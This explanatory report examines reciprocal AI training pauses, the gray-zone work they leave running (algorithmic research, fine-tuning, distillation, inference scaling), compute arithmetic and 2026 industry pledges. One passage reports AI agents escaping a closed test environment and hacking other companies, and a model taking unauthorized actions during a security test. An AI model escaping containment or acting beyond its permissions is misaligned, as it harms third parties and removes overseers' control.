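# Algorithmic research, fine-tuning and inference scaling during a reciprocal AI training pause

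## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

A training pause is an agreed or declared halt to the training of new frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Most proposals define it by a limit on computation. In a reciprocal pause, each side stops its large training runs for as long as the other does. No companies or states have announced a reciprocal pause yet. In 2026, however, two leading American developers each stopped or delayed some training on their own, and more than a thousand AI industry employees asked for the means to slow down jointly. Any such pause faces the difficulty that models can also improve without a large training run.

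### A six-week delay at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Chief executive Dario Amodei made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

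Amodei called it a delay, which he distinguishes from a pause. In the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Still, he considered six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic continued its smaller internal research and development while pretraining was paused. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei publicly acknowledges this and says the work will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Use of the existing models also continued, as customers kept access to the whole Claude line, including two models that Anthropic had released on November 9.

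It is harder to say whether the pause stops post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining. The paragraph on the delay mentions only pretraining. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one batch of models and would now use the time and chips to post-train them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public sham. But post-training would not break the announcement as Amodei worded it, so an employee who saw it happening would have no breach to report.

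Anthropic also restricted some other work. According to Rojas, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests) improved, and it limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety and security work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that there is also an experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on its successors. These measures presumably slow post-training and research somewhat without stopping either.

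The value of six weeks of continued research depends on how fast the research goes. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI assistance. If that estimate is right, six ordinary weeks at Anthropic now produce about as much progress as twelve did in 2025. Some of that progress comes from pretraining, so the research that continues during a pause produces less.

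No rival had promised to wait. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that one day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each step the model predicts the next fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, but it is still a poor assistant.

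Post-training is any training after pretraining that changes the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer can repeat post-training many times on the same pretrained model.

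Inference is the use of the finished model: a question goes in, an answer comes out, and the parameters stay as they were.

Engineers count the computation behind all this in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining it costs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at best. If a cluster of 10,000 of them achieves 40 percent of that speed, the run takes about 17 days.

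Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the same model on one billion tokens. By the same formula, this takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth as much, and the cluster finishes in two and a half minutes.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule forbids or regulates training. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would stop the pretraining in this example but allow the fine-tuning, regardless of what the model learned from either. Draft agreements and laws set different thresholds, but they all apply without regard to what the model learns.

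### Why pause proposals settled on large training runs

The best-known early proposal for a pause set its limit by how powerful a model was, rather than by how much computation its training used. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter whose signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that they wanted an immediate pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's strongest model at the time. This limit was awkward because a developer learns how powerful a model is only after training it, whereas the computation can be calculated in advance from the number of chips and the number of days.

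Anyone drafting a rule had other reasons to target large runs. They need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide, and only a few organizations can pay for them, so an agreement needs few parties. They also produce the new generations of models, whose abilities even their makers cannot fully predict. These reasons are sensible, but most of them concern how easy large runs are to count and find, and they justify the rule only to the extent that dangerous capability comes from such runs.

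In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. On that view, a pause helps by delaying those capabilities, and every route to stronger models that it leaves open shortens the delay.

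### Four kinds of gray-zone activity

Gray-zone activity here means work that makes AI more capable without a new large pretraining run, so a pause may or may not cover it.

Algorithmic research looks for better model designs, training methods and data methods, which let the same computation produce a more capable model. Researchers test ideas on small models, and each trial can stay far below any plausible threshold. A developer can apply the results immediately to whatever training the pause permits, or save them until it ends.

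Developers can also keep training the models they already have. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can add skills to a model that finished pretraining before the pause, and may make it considerably stronger without producing a new model in the usual sense.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A company can distill its own best model to put much of that model's ability into a smaller and cheaper one. It can also distill a competitor's model by sending many questions through the public interface and collecting the answers.

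Inference scaling means getting better results by using more computation each time a model runs. The model may reason at greater length, make many attempts from which a program picks the best, or run as several copies that work together. Its parameters do not change, so a rule about training does not cover inference scaling.

### Reciprocity and defection

The game theory comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why anyone would want a pause to be reciprocal. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer a slower race to a fast one. Each still does better by carrying on, because it takes the lead if its rival stops and avoids falling behind if its rival continues, so both carry on. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the same reasoning from industry experts, who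 doubt that any company can credibly slow down alone.

In a reciprocal pause, a party that cheats gains only the head start between the breach and its discovery, provided its rival will resume training as soon as it discovers the breach. When competitors are a few months apart, an undetected head start of six weeks is still a large advantage, so the pause depends on detecting breaches quickly.

Defection is conduct by one side that breaks a reciprocal pause or defeats its purpose, and so may release the other side from it. A secret pretraining run above the limit is a clear case. A gray-zone case could arise if one party believes it agreed only to stop pretraining, while the other believes both agreed to stop making models more capable. If the first does reinforcement learning during the pause in good faith, the second may conclude that it has been cheating, and the pause could collapse even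 though neither lied.

### What companies pledged and did in 2026

On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. It warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* summarizes two worries: if a developer stopped alone, the least cautious developers would catch up, and a bad actor might use a joint slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Anthropic therefore expected to slow down or pause for a time if verification systems worked and the other leading developers verifiably slowed or paused too, according to a passage reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Fortune (2026) quotes a further condition,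 that well-resourced laboratories in several countries agree to stop on the same terms.

Anthropic's June statement is the closest any developer came in 2026 to offering a reciprocal pause, but its wording is rather loose. In saying "We expect that we would", the company predicts its own behavior. The offer covers frontier AI development as a whole, which could include research and post-training as well as pretraining, and the passages containing it do not list what would have to stop. The offer is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's verdict in November that pausing is infeasible, unless he meant only a pause without the verification that the June statement demands.

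Others were less enthusiastic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should set the rules. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before. The timing is a fair reason to question Anthropic's motive, but it doesn't affect whether the conditions were right.

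On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, prints it in full. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were afraid of AI systems taking over AI research, and a limit on pretraining runs would leave much of that research unrestricted. They did not say which experiments or training methods the tools should govern.

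By then an accident had already led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks. On July 21 the company disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a British government institute's security test.

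"Some training" and "unreleased models" are vague. Both companies traced part of the trouble to their reinforcement learning environments, so a pause in post-training would make sense, but Nolan does not say which stage stopped or whether small experiments continued. OpenAI was more specific about one unreleased research model involved in the break-in. It deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its researchers, which stopped inference as well, though only for that model. Neither company made its pause depend on the other's conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

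In his September essay, Amodei said more about how to pace AI development than about which activities the pacing would cover. He proposed three steps, in which each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A limit on the rate of progress could in principle cover every gray-zone activity, because it applies to results rather than to a particular technique. But it would need a unit for measuring progress, and his three steps do not include one.

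Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow down, while President Trump pushed back. The rivals agreed on slowing down in general and on letting evaluators in, but none of these replies, as reported, included an offer to stop a particular kind of work if the others did the same.

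### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

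The governments have so far stayed near the easy end of that scale. AI was at the top of the agenda before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Around the time of that visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded those steps in his second essay.

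As of early December 2026, a reciprocal training pause between the two states is only a proposal. Neither government has announced that it will halt or limit training runs if the other does. A hotline lets one side warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it does not require either side to train less.

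## Algorithmic research in small experiments

Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a pause that sets a fixed compute limit restricts capabilities less the longer it lasts. Published estimates of how quickly these methods improve differ by more than a factor of ten.

### From an idea to a large run

Research on training methods starts with a proposed change, such as a new optimizer (the rule that sets how far each parameter moves at each step), a different way of connecting the network's layers, or a filter that removes poor web pages before training. Researchers first test the change in an ablation, an experiment in which they train small models that differ in one component. They usually compare the models by their loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen.

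Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablations to find out where past progress came from. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, swapped one component at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. If the old version needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the new one 10^17, the new component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Most of the changes they tried had a gain below 2. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate results predicted a combined gain of 21.7 over an older kind of network, but the components together achieved only 7.9. A laboratory with several promising ideas therefore has to test them together as well as one by one.

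A change that survives goes into a series of larger tests. Researchers train the same recipe at several sizes, retune settings such as the learning rate (which scales each adjustment) and plot loss against computation. The points tend to fall on a curve of the form

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the computation and L₀ the part of the error that no amount of training removes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A better method can lower k, which saves the same fraction of computation at every size, or it can raise α, which saves more as the runs grow.

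With the fitted curve, a developer can predict the loss of a run far larger than any of the tests, and adopt the change if the prediction looks good. Such predictions often fail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports the same complaint from Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Developers therefore run medium-sized tests before they commit months of chip time, and a low compute threshold would stop those tests but not the ablations.

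### Effective compute and a cap that drifts

Effective compute puts better methods and more chips on one scale:

E = C × A

C is the physical computation in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year, when A equals 1. E is the computation that base-year methods would have needed for the same result.

Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples each year. After one year, a run at the cap would achieve what required 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing, and after two years what required 9 × 10^24 FLOP, without anyone breaking the rule. To keep effective compute at its original level, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years.

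Barnett (2026) reaches the same conclusion about any fixed threshold in *The Closing Window*, and adds that the training runs that matter would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt frontier AI. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether one supports such a halt, but the rate is an empirical question.

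### How fast methods have improved

The figure of three comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, to separate the effect of scale from that of release date. The computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three a year, and by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. The study relies on historical data, with no controlled experiments. It also wrongly assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate wrong by up to a factor of nine, and Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5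 to 64.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Ho and coauthors got 6 times a year in 2025 with their main method. Amodei guessed about 4 that year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's own best guess for all training stages together is about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, between 16 and 60 for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. The lowest of these estimates is 2.1 times a year, which Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023.

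| Source of the rate | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years | Cap needed to cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4× | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10^26 | 10^22 |
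| MIRI, low | 16× | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

A cap of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP would be very low, because eight H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed perform that many operations in a day.

But the rates do not all measure the same thing. A catch-up rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Developers can reduce that compute partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, which doesn't help anyone pass the frontier. The MIRI figures are therefore relevant to how soon a small developer could match today's best models, but they probably overstate how far the leaders could advance under a cap. For the leaders, a rate between 2 and 10 seems more plausible to me than either extreme, though the evidence is thin.

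All of these rates also come from a period when developers trained larger models each year. Some of the measured progress may depend on that growth, which a pause would stop.

### Gains that depend on scale

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for much less progress than Ho and colleagues had found. Their ablations, combined with published estimates for innovations they did not test, gave a total gain of less than 100-fold. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extended the curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 rose to 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and a better division of computation between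 model size and training data made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

That second change also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing the computation. The rule gave too little weight to data, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. A DeepMind team corrected it in 2022 with larger runs.

If most past gains came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, a pause slows progress in methods as well as chips. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion, but they extrapolate far beyond their experiments, the largest of which used about 10^18 FLOP. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17. They also leave out post-training and everything after 2023. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 budget in their calculation, so a developer under that cap would keep the large gains from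 existing methods and lose only the further gains that come with larger runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how much that growth might matter. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain, approximately. If it had tried the 2026 methods at the old size, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before their runs have grown much. Under a cap, the gain at constant size is the relevant figure.

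Much of the progress may also come from data, which is easier to improve without large runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han warn that clean data may help small models more than large ones. They also think the main value of model research was to make very large runs possible, a benefit that would be worth little during a pause.

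In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the hardware and computation needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher estimates that training GPT-2 took around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed could perform in under four days. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would permit experiments a thousand times larger.

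Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count gives every innovation the same weight, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few account for most of the gain, so the half that needed more hardware could matter more than the other half. Among innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled each year, so a cap might constrain research more in future than it would have in the past.

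DeepSeek developed DeepSeek-V3 under a hardware limit, because American export controls kept it from buying the best chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.8 million, on better chips, used to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also excludes the experiments before the training run. Even so, the shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to use less compute, and it evidently found ways to do so.

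### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

Algorithmic research needs researchers to supply ideas and code, and chips to test them. If the supply of chips determines how fast research goes, a limit on experimental computation would slow it however many people or AI agents work on it. But if labor can replace chips, better researchers could get around the limit by choosing their experiments more carefully.

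Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In a simple version, research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where L is research labor and K is experimental computation, both set to 1 at the start. Now raise labor a hundredfold and leave the chips alone. With σ = 2, the inputs are substitutes and output rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5, they are complements: output does not quite double, and no further amount of labor can push it past two.

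Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and research labor were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art experiments. Which result holds depends on whether useful research has to be done near frontier scale, and data from four companies could not settle that.

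Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens if AI takes over the research labor. Better AI would find better methods, which would produce better AI, and progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, which is 1 if doubling all research effort to date doubles efficiency. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below. According to Epoch AI, published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks the faster rates of progress found since those estimates push r up, and that gains from scale push it down. He leans toward strong compute bottlenecks but does not rule out an explosion.

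*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computation for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A halt to large pretraining runs would restrict only training computation, and it would free the chips those runs would have used. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computation^0.45. By that formula, a company that used the freed chips to double its experimental computation would speed up its research by 37 percent. A pause could therefore accelerate algorithmic research unless the agreement also limits experiments or the company moves staff elsewhere, as Anthropic did with more than 100 employees.

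### AI systems as researchers

Automated research matters for a pause because AI models do the work through inference. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. A developer could therefore add automated researchers during a pause without training a new model or hiring anyone.

People disagree about how much AI already contributes to AI research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company would reach the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if AI made its progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might soon reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, based on METR's investigation of the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation.

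METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company with more productive researchers has an incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once those chips are counted. In a recent post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) offered another explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, AI research labor explains less of the acceleration, and a pause that permits post-training would not restrict the actual cause.

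In direct tests, AI agents have shown modest ability at algorithmic research. METR had agents compete in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the result by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while older models made no real improvement. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the ideas usable in principle, but found most of them to be parameter tweaks. METR (2026) cautions that such benchmarks often differ from work on highly optimized frontier methods. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on a new test that AI cannot yet do so.

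An agent that cannot invent a new architecture could still contribute a lot by writing code, running ablations and filtering data all night. Patel and Han note that data work is especially suited to automation because an agent can train models on different datasets and see which does better. An analysis on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. This suggests faster engineering but provides little evidence about the quality of research ideas.

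### What OpenAI's loss record shows

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave outsiders a rare look at the results of such research. The paper reports the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

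In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR. All were measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

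The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. Yet OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mainly through post-training. Mowshowitz also mentions that the company changed how it splits text into tokens, that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two broader capability indices do not show the break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

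Even if the break is real, the record does not show how much of it came from algorithms. Loss reflects effective compute, the product of C and A, and the chart plots loss against release date instead of training compute, so a larger run and a better method would look the same. To separate them, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used to train each model and, as Davidson proposes, the results of its new methods at the old scale.

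A LessWrong comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a plausible mixture of causes. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated methods together, and then used chips it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true, only that any alternative should have to be a better explanation. The account fits the timing well and doesn't require a sudden jump in the rate of discovery.

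### Methods stored until training resumes

During a training pause, a developer can test a method at the permitted size, add it to the recipe for its next large model and wait for the pause to end. If gw is right, OpenAI has already shown by accident what might follow. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised the same concern about limits on pretraining, since laboratories could spend the time finding better ways to train. Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, so developers might accumulate more improvements during a pause that year than past rates suggest.

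The algorithmic progress that accumulates during a pause can be calculated from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute normally grows by a factor of 12.3 a year, or about 3.6 doublings. If large runs stop for a year while research continues at its usual rate, the first run afterwards, using the same chips, has three times the effective compute of the last run before the pause, or about 1.6 doublings. Measured in doublings, research alone has preserved 44 percent of a normal year's growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the share would be 62 percent.

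Six weeks of research at these rates would raise efficiency by about 14 or 30 percent. That is consistent with Amodei's statement that continued work at Anthropic will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

If the developer also keeps buying chips during the year, its first run afterwards can use both the new chips and the new methods, and effective compute jumps by the full factor of 12.3. The pause then delays the next model and gives safety researchers time, but once that run finishes, the company is no further from dangerous capabilities than it would have been without the pause.

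Some stored methods will work less well than expected, because nobody has tried them at full size. The number depends on the cap. Tests at 10^24 FLOP are 1 percent of the size of a planned 10^26 run and should predict its results fairly reliably, whereas a cap of 10^21 would leave a gap of five orders of magnitude. After a strict pause, developers would probably need some time for medium-sized tests before they could trust their new recipes.

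In a reciprocal pause, each side also has to guess how much algorithmic progress the other has made but not yet used in large training runs. Small experiments are hard to detect, and a side that discovers a better method has no reason to announce it. The side that does more research during the pause starts ahead when training resumes, even if both sides kept to the limits on large runs. Ending the agreement would not undo that lead, because progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse.

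## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on existing models

A developer that discovers a better pretraining method during a pause cannot use it at full scale until the pause ends. Post-training brings benefits sooner, because the developer can start using a stronger version of an existing model within weeks. According to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

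### From examples to trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning runs the pretraining algorithm on a small set of chosen examples, each with a prompt and a good answer. The model predicts the answer token by token, as it predicted text in pretraining. Developers usually ignore its errors in predicting the prompt, because they want it to learn to answer questions rather than write them.

DeepSeek has published the details of one such dataset, used to fine-tune its January 2025 reasoning model R1. R1 started from the same pretrained base as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 800,000 fine-tuning examples averaging 5,355 tokens. For about 600,000 of them, an earlier version of the model generated several solutions to a reasoning problem, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Fine-tuning made two to three passes over the data, a total of 9 to 13 billion tokens. That is less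 than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining.

For fine-tuning, someone or something has to write good answers first. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score them. The developer picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several rollouts for each task, and a program gives each rollout a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it fails. The algorithm then computes

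advantage = score − average score for the same task

and changes the parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The updated model goes on to the next batch.

Suppose the model generates 16 rollouts for a problem, the number DeepSeek used in one of its experiments, and four are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

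RL therefore needs tasks of the right difficulty, and harder ones as the model improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the coding company Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. When Composer began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests are used to score the result. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. This process doesn't require a new pretrained model, but it does require a steady supply of tasks that a computer can check.

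### What post-training adds

A score that rises by ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one that rises by ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements as compute-equivalent gains, the unit that researchers also use for ablations. If the original model took computation C to train, and an unimproved model would need C′ to perform as well as the improved one, the gain is

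CEG = C′ / C

If a pause caps training at 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning has a gain of 5, a fine-tuned model at the cap performs like one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at least on the tasks in question.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques from before 2024 and found that most had a gain above 5 and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1 percent as much computation as its pretraining.

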